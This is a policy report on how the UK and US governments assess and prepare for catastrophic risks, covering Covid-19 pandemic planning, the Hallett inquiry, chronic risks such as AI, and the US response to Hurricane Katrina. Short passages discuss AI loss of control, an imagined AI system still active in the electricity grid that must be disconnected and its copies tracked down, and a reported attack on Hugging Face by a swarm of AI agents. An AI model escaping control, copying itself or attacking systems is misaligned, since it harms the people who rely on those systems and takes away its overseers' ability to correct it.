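Officials did a lot of work on pandemic flu, much of it in committees. The health department had a Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme Board. In 2016 the government tested its plans for a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the next year the department and the Cabinet Office set up a second body, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Public Health England had separate teams for exercises, training, mathematical modelling and behavioural science, among others. Hallett found that even with all these groups, the UK had no permanent organisation able to respond on a large scale to a health emergency. It got one only in October 2021, when the UK Health Security Agency was created.

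Ministers were less involved than one might expect from the ranking. They had abolished the cabinet sub-committee on threats and hazards, so no group of ministers continuously oversaw one of the country's biggest risks.

Officials did not update the 2011 pandemic flu strategy. It included no lessons from exercises held after 2011, such as Cygnus, or from other countries' experience of Ebola, SARS or MERS. In November 2018 officials recorded that the strategy needed a "refresh", and a year later that it needed one within six months.

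During that period the government was also preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union, under a plan called Operation Yellowhammer, and departments moved staff from pandemic work to help. But the delay to the refresh probably made little difference to the UK's response to Covid-19. Whitty told the inquiry that officials had intended only a minor update, and Hallett doubts that it would have corrected the strategy's main faults. More staff in 2019 might have improved the flu plan without adding a way to suppress a coronavirus.

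Research funding was modest for the country's top-ranked risk. One useful way to prepare is to design a study before a disease appears and start it as soon as there are patients. From 2009 to January 2020, the health department's research institute committed about £3.8 million to nine such studies. That is roughly £380,000 a year, while the institute spends more than £1 billion a year in total. It also funded other pandemic research, but Hallett thinks the programme of ready-made studies needs much more money and ambition.

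Some of the earlier work was useful in 2020. Whitty said the UK put more early emphasis on research than most comparable countries did. Officials had also worked on a Pandemic Influenza Bill by 2019, so they had already considered some of the legal powers that a pandemic might require. Any masks and gloves bought for flu could protect a nurse from a coronavirus too, although flu antivirals could not treat it. (The inquiry left government stockpiles to a later report.)

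Other tools were not in place when the disease arrived. The Office for National Statistics had to start its infection survey, which scientists abroad came to admire, from scratch. Walport had earlier commissioned guidance on the questions scientists would need to answer about a new disease and the data this would require. But when Covid-19 came, Vallance said, the government had so little data that it was "flying more blind than you would wish to".

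### Could officials have foreseen it?

Hallett rejects the argument that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have predicted it. Several government bodies, including the Department of Health and Social Care and the Government Office for Science, had made this argument to the inquiry. SARS had already shown that a coronavirus could spread between people and across borders. In 2015 a single traveller returning from the Middle East set off a large outbreak of MERS in South Korean hospitals. Two experts in emergency planning, David Alexander and Bruce Mann, also told the inquiry that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form.

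Britain may have had a coronavirus pandemic before Covid-19. A pandemic that began in 1889 killed about 132,000 people in the UK, and scientists still don't know whether flu or a coronavirus caused it.

Hallett argues that officials could have foreseen that a new pathogen other than flu might reach pandemic scale, and should have assessed what would happen if it did. They could have done this without expecting a coronavirus pandemic in 2020 or ranking one above flu. Experts across the Western world considered flu the greatest danger of this kind, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Her criticism seems right, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. The department's own advisers had told it in 2013 that they could not estimate how bad a new disease might be, which is a good reason for not settling on 200 deaths.

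Hammond gave a more practical defence. She said that no government could plan for everything, so the UK used its assessments to identify capabilities it could adapt quickly as events unfolded. She also said her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios. Writing four extra scenarios for each risk on a list of 90 would add 360 scenarios to research, check and keep up to date.

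But Hammond's secretariat could have written one or two more scenarios for the risk it ranked first without doing the same for every other risk. It did include limited variations in 2016 and 2019. Adapting capabilities also makes sense only if the capabilities exist. Whitty and Vallance both told the inquiry that flexible building blocks are better than a separate plan for every disease, which is close to Hammond's view. The missing building block was large-scale testing and tracing, and officials might have noticed this sooner if they had worked through even one scenario that required it.

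### What has changed since Covid-19

The government replaced its flu scenario with a more general pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment, and the 2026 public register lists a pandemic of an unknown disease. The UK Government (2025) reported its other changes in a July 2025 update on the inquiry's recommendations. The Cabinet Office now jointly leads planning for every risk that could affect the whole country. For each catastrophic risk, officials have written an internal plan with rough thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take over the response.

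Ministers rejected some of Hallett's main proposals. She wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each of these risks, but the UK Government kept it, arguing that the department with day-to-day responsibility has the expertise and contacts. It gave the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department would work to restore the supply while others dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools. The government also judged that a single strategy for all such emergencies would be unwieldy.

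The UK government has started to change how it assesses risks. Officials planned to start reviewing how to give alternative scenarios more prominence in late 2025. They are working with the Royal Academy of Engineering to test its proposal to weigh preparedness alongside impact. Outside experts now challenge the assumptions behind the scores, and officials are developing software to show how risks affect one another.

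The government scheduled Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic exercise involving all four UK nations, for September to November 2025. It planned to use the exercise's interim findings in a new pandemic strategy, which the health department has since published. The department was also writing a response plan for respiratory diseases that it would later adapt to diseases that spread in other ways. After Pegasus, the government proposed holding a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

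Under the new system, a big increase in a risk's estimated impact makes that risk a priority for an exercise. This direct link between a changed assessment and required action was largely missing before Covid-19. An exercise still achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Hallett asked governments to publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six. The UK Government says publication may take up to a year.

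Most of the changes in the update, which is the government's report on its own progress, are to committees, plans, data systems and exercises. These changes should make a missing capability easier to notice, but providing it still requires funding. The government's earlier plan for improving resilience, published in 2022, came with no new money, according to Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's crisis unit.

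### Competition on the list and competition for staff

The pandemic case gives little support to the claim that everyday risks draw attention away from catastrophic ones when both are on the same list. Pandemic flu ranked above floods and storms for almost 15 years, and Hallett did not include competition from these more familiar hazards among the flaws she identified in the assessments. The 2011 strategy would probably have looked the same if officials had removed floods and snowstorms from the register in 2010.

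Two catastrophes on the list also competed with each other. Hallett thinks it was understandable to give priority to flu, but says officials did so to the effective exclusion of other diseases. They believed the flu plan would also cover a coronavirus, so they saw no need for a second plan and didn't have to take money from coronavirus planning to favour flu. A separate list of biological dangers would not have solved the problem if it had contained the same two scenarios.

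Competition for staff did more obvious harm, but the competing work was not on the register. Staff moved from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer because of a political deadline. Flu's top rank did not protect their posts, though a reserved team or budget might have. According to Hammond's evidence, her secretariat also had to assess every risk on the list with limited staff. Routine hazards could in principle have taken up time that her analysts needed for pandemics, but she did not say that this happened, and a unit that considers one risk the most serious in the country can choose to spend more time on it.

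The evidence that the list drew attention to a rare catastrophe is better, though mixed. Flu had a high rank, a national strategy and two boards. New diseases other than flu had a low estimated death toll, and the inquiry could find no national plan for them. We would expect this pattern if officials prepared for whatever looked worst in the assessment. However, the government wrote the 2011 strategy after a real flu pandemic and Hine's review of it, and experts were already worried about flu for reasons unrelated to the register. Flu might well have received most of this attention anyway.

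After flu reached the top of the register, its rank seems to have made little difference. The Treasury didn't plan for it, the strategy went more than eight years without an update, and the research institute spent little on studies that it could start at once. This fits the hypothesis that a register has little effect on preparation, except that the scenarios do seem to have mattered. Planners prepared to manage the deaths in the flu scenario and assumed that an outbreak of a new disease would stay small. Moving flu from first place to fifth might have changed very little, but with a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, planners would have had to consider who would trace contacts.

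## Why did the UK move chronic risks, including AI, to a separate document?

The UK government took chronic risks, such as an ageing population, out of the National Risk Register because emergency planners could do little about them and the register's scoring method didn't suit such risks. In the August 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office said it wanted the register to be "most usable by resilience practitioners", meaning people in emergency services, charities and businesses who prepare for disasters.

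Officials score an acute risk by the chance that it will happen at least once within two or five years. Climate change and organised crime are already happening, so both would always get the top likelihood score, and readers couldn't tell whether either was getting worse. Chronic risks also need different people and timescales. A flood team works in hours and days, while officials trying to slow antibiotic resistance may spend decades changing how doctors and farmers use the drugs. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2025 edition that governments tend to deal with chronic risks by changing policy, whereas acute risks may need an emergency response.

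The 2020 edition of the register was the last to include chronic risks. Officials then removed them from the classified assessment, and later from the public register. For almost two years after August 2023, the public had little to replace that coverage. A separate classified assessment existed by January 2025, but the register published that month gave only the names of the assessment's 26 risks. The public version, the Chronic Risks Analysis, was published in July 2025.

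### How officials assess a risk that is already happening

The Cabinet Office developed the new method with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. They consulted experts inside and outside government and chose 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The risks include terrorism, plant pests and skills shortages.

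For each risk, officials first gathered research on the current situation and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to imagine how the risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

For example, in its entry on the dominance of global technology companies, the UK government begins with present evidence, such as the market power of a few large firms, and then considers whether those firms might one day threaten to leave a country unless it cuts their taxes. The map connects this slow build-up of power to two sudden emergencies from the register: a cyber attack on a retail bank and the loss of the transatlantic telecommunications cables. If a few companies own most of the cables, customers have fewer alternatives when those cables break.

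Officials listed the 26 chronic risks together but did not score them for likelihood and impact. This avoids false precision about problems such as biodiversity loss, but it means the list does not help a minister with enough money to tackle only one risk decide which to choose.

The government suggests that organisations use the analysis in workshops. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that people don't just choose the ones they already worry about, and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and companies can't recruit enough security staff to keep up. The group then imagines the consequences up to 20 years ahead and agrees on three priorities.

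A company could easily discover a weakness this way. But the exercise doesn't produce anything like the casualty targets officials derive from acute risks, so it would be harder to check later whether anyone had prepared.

Only 25 of the 26 risks have a chapter. The missing one is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The government is still reviewing its analysis of that risk. It plans to publish a new edition of the document before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029.

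### The House of Lords and the two-year window

Before the split, a House of Lords committee examined how the government assessed risks. After hearing from 85 witnesses and reading a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the assessment suited neither chronic risks nor rare, severe ones.

One of the main objections was that officials looked only two years ahead. This matters most when a danger is growing. If the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.5% and doubles every year, the chance that it happens is about 1.5% within two years but nearly 15% within five. An official looking only two years ahead would see a remote possibility and might wait until there was little time left to prepare.

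A research group at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave the committee a similar warning. It said that failing to recognise how fast a risk can go from unlikely to likely was "a significant blind spot".

Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, argued that the shorter window let officials describe a risk in more detail and with less uncertainty. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hargreaves was surely right that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but a precise two-year forecast is little help in deciding whether to start a ten-year project.

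The committee asked for a five-year window and an additional 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant ones. It also wanted officials to reassess all risks annually and fast-changing ones more often. The Cabinet Office said the Lords inquiry had informed its review, and in 2023 it extended the window to five years for accidents and natural hazards. But it moved chronic risks to a different process, while the committee had wanted them assessed over a longer period within the existing one.

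The committee thought that officials' focus on what might happen within two years put both chronic problems and rare disasters at a disadvantage. If that is right, removing climate change or biased software from the list would not make a rare catastrophe seem more important, because officials would still be judging it over two years.

The Lords thought the government's assessment was too long. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told them that the 38 risks in the 2020 public register gave little guidance on where to spend money. The 2023 edition had 89 entries, even though the government had removed chronic risks. Most of the increase probably came from the government declassifying much more of its assessment for that edition.

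The committee wanted officials to plan mainly for the consequences that many emergencies share. It also wanted a short list of risks that had very severe consequences or needed specialised planning. Hallett later made a similar distinction when she proposed that the Cabinet Office should lead preparation for emergencies that could affect the whole country. Both proposals separate risks by severity, but the government separated them by how quickly they develop. As a result, the register still lists pandemics alongside heavy snow, and the other document lists AI alongside plant pests.

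Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, offered the committee another way to divide the list. He groups risks by how governments need to manage them and names the groups after figures in Greek myth. His Cassandra group covers harms that are likely and severe but arrive long after their cause, such as climate change. His Pandora's box group covers risks whose likelihood and size are uncertain and whose damage would be widespread and irreversible. The committee recommended his system, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already used versions of it.

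Algorithmic bias and loss of control would hardly belong in the same group under Renn's system. People can measure and correct bias in a hiring tool today, but nobody knows how likely a serious loss of control is or whether anyone could reverse it. The UK government classes both as AI risks because they come from the same technology.

### The case for keeping slow and sudden risks together

Covid-19 is the best evidence against separating chronic and acute risks. Hallett found that before the pandemic, improvements in the UK's health had slowed and health inequalities had widened. Many people had heart disease, diabetes, respiratory illness or obesity, and health and care services were running close to or beyond capacity even in normal times. This left the country more vulnerable to the virus. People in deprived areas and from some ethnic minority groups were significantly more likely to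 catch Covid-19 and die from it.

Hallett criticised planners for neglecting these vulnerabilities in their risk assessments. They had a scenario for how the disease might behave but had thought too little about the health of the people it would infect. A planner who knows that diabetes is twice as common in one district as in another can expect the same number of infections to put more people in hospital in the first district.

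Ministers have accepted much of this. In the foreword to the Chronic Risks Analysis, Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, wrote that underinvestment in public services and a long failure to address inequality had made the pandemic worse. However, the problems Hallett described did not get their own entries, even in a separate document for chronic risks. None of the 26 headings mentions the population's general ill health or overstretched hospitals. The closest are the impact of demographic change and the "disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons".

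The government now tries to connect the two documents through the departments that own acute risks. In October 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer that policy makers were "encouraged" to consider how chronic risks might affect acute ones (Cabinet Office, *Climate Change*, 2025). By July 2026 the government had made this compulsory, and risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks worsen the emergencies they are responsible for whenever officials update the assessment or the register.

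Antibiotic resistance could provide an example of this evidence. In a pandemic, some patients who survive the virus get bacterial infections, and more of them will die if antibiotics no longer work. The 2025 pandemic scenario implies 1.34 million hospital patients. As an illustration, if a tenth of them got a bacterial infection and the share that antibiotics can't cure rose from 5% to 20%, the number of untreatable infections would rise from 6,700 to 26,800.

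That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital planner, but it would not show on the register's main chart. A pandemic already has the highest impact score, so another 20,100 untreatable infections would not change its position. The new rule could still change the scores of less severe risks and improve the plans for the worst ones.

The rule covers chronic risks only where they make emergencies worse. Antibiotic resistance also kills people in years without a pandemic. Biased hiring software can keep someone from getting a job without making any flood or power cut more severe, so the people who assess those emergencies have no reason to mention it. Only the Chronic Risks Analysis and ordinary policy cover harms like these.

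### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The four-page AI chapter itself lists everyday and catastrophic risks together. Officials focused on frontier AI, the most capable models that can do many different tasks, but noted that many of the risks apply more widely.

Officials discuss algorithmic bias in some detail. AI systems can make unfair decisions because of biases in their training data, and a lack of diversity among developers could make this worse. They warn that biases around race, gender, ability and class could be particularly harmful to vulnerable groups. They also cover privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, energy use and attackers who insert harmful data to distort a system's results.

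The chapter gives less space to catastrophic misuse. Officials mention cyber attacks several times but biological weapons only once, on the map of connections, where they note that frontier AI may help someone design them. They do not mention loss of control, though they warn generally that advances in AI may outpace safety measures.

| Harm | What the AI chapter covers | Connected acute risk |
|---|---|---|
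| Algorithmic bias | Causes, unfair decisions and vulnerable groups | None |
| Cyber attacks | Greater sophistication and easier access for attackers | Cyber attack |
| Biological weapons | One line about design | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |
| Loss of control | Nothing | None |

The chapter provides little evidence that bias crowded out loss of control. It covers copyright and energy use, so there was also room for a sentence on loss of control. Officials may have thought they had already covered the subject, because the government has a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

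The chapter gives bias extra space but doesn't offer a remedy for it. Its three examples of mitigation are the AI Security Institute, an NHS laboratory for AI in health care and a laboratory for AI security research that the government announced in 2024. Officials don't describe any of them as a way to reduce bias. These are only examples, and British equality law can apply to a discriminatory hiring tool whether or not the chapter mentions that law. Still, anyone who judged the government's priorities by the number of sentences on each risk would probably overestimate its effort on bias and underestimate its effort on security.

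AI also changes faster than most of the other 25 risks. The government, citing a 2023 review, reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. If that rate held, it would grow eight to sixteen times in a year. More computing power doesn't translate directly into more danger, but a chapter that officials may not revise until 2029 is likely to go out of date quickly. In the acute register, officials can now update a risk whenever the evidence changes.

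### AI in the registers from 2023 to 2026

AI was already prominent enough in 2023 that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, wrote in his foreword to the register that technologies such as AI brought "opportunities, but also a number of risks". Yet the government left AI out of that edition's main list because it considered AI a chronic risk.

In January 2025 the Cabinet Office was less definite, describing AI as having implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". But its two examples, an increase in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, would normally develop slowly and be of little use in planning an emergency response.

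In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not answer yes or no in his reply, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said the government kept all its scenarios under review to ensure they were the most appropriate for emergency planning. He added that AI was in the Chronic Risks Analysis and that the science department's AI risk register covered loss of control.

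In the July 2026 register, the government still classed AI as a chronic risk. It said it was monitoring how AI affected the acute risks, and gave the example of attackers using AI to launch cyber attacks faster and with less skill. The edition added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, according to Defence Online (2026), a trade publication. AI could make such attacks more likely or more damaging, but the same entries would also cover attacks carried out without AI. The government's guide described no loss-of-control scenario among the new risks.

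Another addition, "digital resilience failure", shows how a technology can be listed as an acute risk. The entry appeared two years after the global IT outage of July 2024, on which it is partly based, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers. Officials gave the risk an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. An AI scenario could be added in the same way, but planners would then have no scenario to work with until after the first serious incident.

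### Should AI have an acute scenario?

The strongest argument for adding an acute AI entry is that the government already lists many other slow problems as both chronic and acute risks. Animal disease is one of the 26 chronic risks, but the 2025 register also had separate acute entries for foot and mouth disease, bird flu, African horse sickness and African swine fever. Terrorism, cyber security and plant pests also have a chronic entry for the long-term trend and acute entries for particular events. AI has only a chronic entry, which the government could keep while adding an acute scenario for a sudden failure.

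Climate change raises the same issue. In October 2025, Jarvis answered a question about climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a gradual change can become abrupt or hard to reverse. He said that climate change was a chronic risk that could make floods and wildfires more frequent and severe. That is true, but it doesn't address abrupt change. "Chronic" describes how a problem usually develops, but people who plan for sudden events can easily take it as a reason to leave the problem to someone else.

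If the register has no scenario for a risk, people may not prepare for it. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed 300 airports in 12 European countries, affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register mentioned volcanoes. Debbie Lewis, a resilience consultant, told the Lords committee that nobody had prepared for the effects of an eruption because of this omission.

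The Iceland volcano case is only moderate evidence that adding a risk to a register leads to preparation. Sir John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time, said "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". That oversight may explain the lack of preparation better than the missing entry does. British officials have thought about loss of control, since they put it in another register, but they may lack a scenario that reaches the local emergency planners who use the main register.

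Listing AI as an acute risk could also lead to a national exercise, since a risk now becomes a priority for one when its estimated impact rises sharply. AI has no impact score, so it can't qualify this way, even if officials think it has become more dangerous.

The government can reasonably reply that it never intended the register to include every danger. Officials choose a representative set of emergencies and rely on all-hazards planning for the rest. If an AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, hospitals would need the same generators as after a storm. A long list of possible causes would give planners more to read but might not change what they bought or practised.

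That answer fails where the response has to be different, as it was for flu and Covid-19. Engineers can usually repair a power line after a storm without worrying that the storm will interfere. If an AI system were still active in the network, someone might first have to disconnect it, find any copies and decide which other systems were safe to use. An AI scenario would be worth adding if it made officials settle who had the authority and skills to do this, but not if it only described another power cut.

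Officials would also struggle to score such a scenario. An AI system acting outside human direction may fit neither the method for attacks nor the one for accidents, because there might be no human attacker and there would be few past cases to study. This is a better reason to show wide uncertainty on the chart than to leave the scenario out, since the register already includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, for which there is also little historical data.

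AI risks can be acute as well as chronic. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The government published the register on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A three-day intrusion is a discrete event, but a break-in at one company falls far short of the national harm that the register is meant to cover.

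The government has begun to plan for sudden AI emergencies, even though its register classed AI as a chronic risk. Its announcement about autonomous AI systems came in October 2026, three months after it published the register.

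## Did all-hazards planning in the United States balance attention across threats?

American politicians concentrated on one threat despite all-hazards planning. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress devoted most of its grants for local emergency services to preparing for terrorism, although firefighters and paramedics could use most of the same skills in a hurricane. The national plans covered pandemics, but in early 2020 the country was short of masks and could test very few people for Covid-19.

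### From a list of threats to a number of beds

UK officials start by scoring risks, whereas American planners focus on the jobs an emergency would require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. One expert it consulted for *Homeland Security* (2005) described the response at the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar jobs at one site: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

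In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set up after the September 11 attacks, published a national list of what emergency services should be able to do. Its officials began with 15 disaster scenarios and listed the tasks each would require, more than 1,600 in all. They chose about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities. One was medical surge, the ability to treat far more patients than local hospitals normally can.

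The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which has been part of DHS since 2003, has states and large cities do something similar for themselves. The process is called a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. Take an imaginary river county of 200,000 people. Officials first choose threats that could realistically happen there and would stretch them most, say a flood, a chlorine leak from a railway tank car and a flu pandemic. They then describe a bad version of each and estimate its effects:

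| Scenario | People to evacuate | People needing shelter | People needing hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 30,000 | 4,000 | 150 |
| Chlorine leak | 12,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Flu pandemic | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

Finally, they base the target for each capability on the scenario that requires the most of it, much as UK officials do with casualty numbers. Here the targets for evacuation and shelter come from the flood, and the target for hospital care comes from the pandemic. Targets also include times, so the county might aim to shelter 4,000 people within 12 hours and look after them for two weeks. If it has room for only 2,500, it needs another 1,500 places, perhaps through an agreement with a neighbouring county.

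However, a single number doesn't show how quickly patients would arrive or what they would need. The 600 chlorine patients would arrive within hours, many needing the chemical washed off, while the 3,000 pandemic patients would arrive over months and need to be isolated. A hospital could meet the target without being ready for either. The neighbouring county might also have spare beds after a chlorine leak, but probably not in a pandemic.

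### Where the money went after 2001

GAO concluded that DHS's main plans in 2005 took an all-hazards approach. The plans used general terms such as "incident management", and 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and accidents alike. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, for example by collecting intelligence. The sixth was protecting infrastructure against terrorists. GAO noted that this also overlapped with ordinary safety work, since shatterproof glass helps in a storm as well as a bombing.

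The scenarios behind the list were much less balanced. Twelve of the 15 were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. The White House's Homeland Security Council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, partly because it thought emergency services already knew how to handle such events and it wanted to concentrate on less familiar ones.

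They also ignored how likely each scenario was, because they had so little data on terrorism. Ignoring likelihood is reasonable for working out what skills a country might need, but as GAO noted, it gave DHS no clear way to decide which gaps to fund first.

Congress had already decided much of the balance between terrorism and other hazards through its funding. In the 2005 financial year, it gave almost $2.4 billion to three grant programmes for terrorism preparedness and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards, so almost three of every four dollars were explicitly for terrorism preparedness. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown about fifteenfold since 2001, from a combined $130 million to nearly $2 billion.

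It is harder to say whether terrorism programmes took money from other risks. Grants for all hazards also grew substantially between 2001 and 2005, but more slowly, so terrorism programmes mostly received a larger share of new money. The government's proposal for 2006 looks more like crowding out, because it would have cut grants for fire departments from $715 million to $500 million while giving terrorism programmes about $2.6 billion. However, GAO's figures do not show that the cut paid for the increase in terrorism funding.

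Terrorism grants could also pay for equipment useful in a flood, such as radios, so the three-quarters share makes the spending look narrower than it was. Local emergency services still thought the emphasis was wrong. GAO asked departments whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered disagreed. The sample was not representative, but the complaint was common enough that DHS encouraged more flexible use of the grant money in 2005.

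Money for terrorism preparedness did not necessarily go to the places most at risk of an attack either. Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the main grant programme, and these minimum payments took 40% of the total. Warren Rudman, a former senator who had co-chaired two commissions on terrorism preparedness, said in Roll Call's *Katrina Is a Warning* (2005) that much of the money had gone to the wrong places and that a town of 300 people did not need a SWAT team.

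### What Hurricane Katrina exposed

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, less than three weeks after GAO released its report. The levees protecting New Orleans failed, and much of the city flooded. More than 1,500 people died across the region.

Before Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans's director of homeland security, Terry Ebbert, asked to use federal grant money to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police officers and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Federal officials refused. The House of Representatives included this account in its inquiry report, *A Failure of Initiative*. Senate investigators found that when Katrina struck, the fire department owned no boats and the police department owned five.

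Ebbert's case is a clear example of crowding out. He had identified a likely danger and a cheap way to prepare for it, but he said the grant rules tied most spending to weapons of mass destruction. Alabama had a similar problem with training. It held or joined about 50 exercises a year, and state officials said federal rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism. Some planners got round this by adding a token weapon to the scenario and then practising an evacuation they would need in any disaster.

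Suzanne Mencer, who had run the DHS office in charge of the grants, said local officials were reading the rules too narrowly. A city could buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it would also help in a terrorist attack. Another former official said the 2004 grants had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment with both uses, including $925 million for communications systems that different agencies could share. But this spending did not come close to fixing communication between agencies. Mississippi's governor, Haley Barbour, called the lack of reliable shared communications the most critical problem in his state during Katrina.

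FEMA had also lost money and staff. Its director, Michael Brown, claimed its basic operating budget had fallen by 14.8% since it joined DHS. Officials had moved most of its grant programmes for state and local preparedness to an office with a law enforcement background. Brown argued that this split one all-hazards mission into "two artificially separate preparedness categories of terrorism and natural disasters". Brown had a motive to blame the reorganisation, since many people blamed him for the response to Katrina, but he had already objected to the move in 2003, before Katrina.

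Dave Liebersbach, president of the state emergency managers' association, also objected. In April 2005, four months before Hurricane Katrina, he told a House subcommittee that if the country faced another hurricane season like 2004's in five years' time, "we will fail the way we are going".

The DHS Office of Inspector General largely agreed with the critics. Its 2006 report, *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities*, concluded that work on terrorism had overshadowed work on natural hazards "both in perception and in application". It also linked the difficulties during Katrina to weaknesses in FEMA's grants, staffing, training and planning for catastrophes.

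The focus on terrorism cannot explain the whole failure, though. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) found that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe, even before it joined DHS. After a storm in 1998, three years before the September 11 attacks, Louisiana asked the agency for help planning for a catastrophic hurricane, but little happened for six years.

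In 2004 officials finally rehearsed such a disaster in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. They estimated that flooding in New Orleans could threaten 60,000 lives and trap hundreds of thousands of people. The exercise foreshadowed most of Katrina's effects, but the resulting plans were still incomplete when the storm hit. Unlike British officials before Covid-19, officials in Louisiana had a scenario that closely resembled the disaster they faced, but they still did not have enough boats or a way to evacuate people who had no cars.

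In *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Carafano (2006) argued that the biggest federal shortfall was a lack of attention to catastrophic disasters in general. That seems right, and it fits the House inquiry's view that FEMA's system would have coped with a less severe storm. The federal government had neglected the worst hurricanes before it became preoccupied with terrorism, and its new focus then made some of the gaps harder to fill.

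### Where pandemics stood after 2011

In March 2011 President Obama issued a directive on national preparedness, Presidential Policy Directive 8. To support it, DHS led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which covered natural disasters, accidents and attacks that could test the whole country's preparedness. Officials published a summary that December and kept the detailed results classified.

The summary listed 23 kinds of event, including pandemics, floods, wildfires, dam failures, cyber attacks and nuclear terrorism. The pandemic scenario was a severe flu that made about 78 million people ill, a quarter of the population at the time. Officials warned that a virulent strain could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that undiscovered diseases might also be a serious risk. But they did not publish a ranking, so nobody outside government could tell whether a pandemic ranked above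 or below a hurricane.

The officials deliberately left out chronic problems and everyday causes of death, such as cancer and car accidents. Like the UK register, the assessment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when routine harms and catastrophes share a list. It is better evidence about whether listing a catastrophe leads to preparation.

### Masks, a flu exercise and Covid-19

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's reserve of medicines and medical equipment. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, it released about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The government did not fully replace them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million looser surgical masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials estimated the country might need in a year of severe pandemic.

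The stockpile's managers had to prepare for many health emergencies with one budget, and they spent much of it on another rare catastrophe, an anthrax attack. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million went to anthrax vaccines. Even at a dollar each, replacing 85 million masks would have cost $85 million, about a sixth of one year's budget. Storing masks and replacing expired ones would have added to the cost, but the government could probably have afforded many more if it had spent less on anthrax.

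Officials knew about the weakness before Covid-19. From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises on a new flu that spread from China to the United States. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill, 7.7 million needed hospital care and 586,000 died. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states didn't know how best to request supplies. The exercises also showed that American manufacturers could not make enough protective equipment and imports would be hard to get when every country wanted them.

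The department finished its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. That left almost no time to act on the report, but the masks had been missing for a decade, and officials could have found the shortage without an exercise.

Some shared functions did help in 2020. FEMA began coordinating the federal response in March and used its experience of moving supplies. States opened emergency operations centres and called up the National Guard, as they would after a hurricane. Engineers turned a New York convention centre into a hospital within days. For the first time, every state was under a major disaster declaration for the same event, so federal money could reach them through a system they already knew.

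American planners rely on help from places that a disaster has not hit, which left the system weak when COVID-19 hit many states at once. After a hurricane in Florida, Georgia can send ambulances and nurses, but in spring 2020 Georgia needed them itself. Many states bid against one another for masks.

All-hazards skills were also not enough to produce a working COVID-19 test. The first kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a faulty component, and until the end of February 2020 federal rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own tests. The country lost several weeks in which health workers might have found and isolated more early cases.

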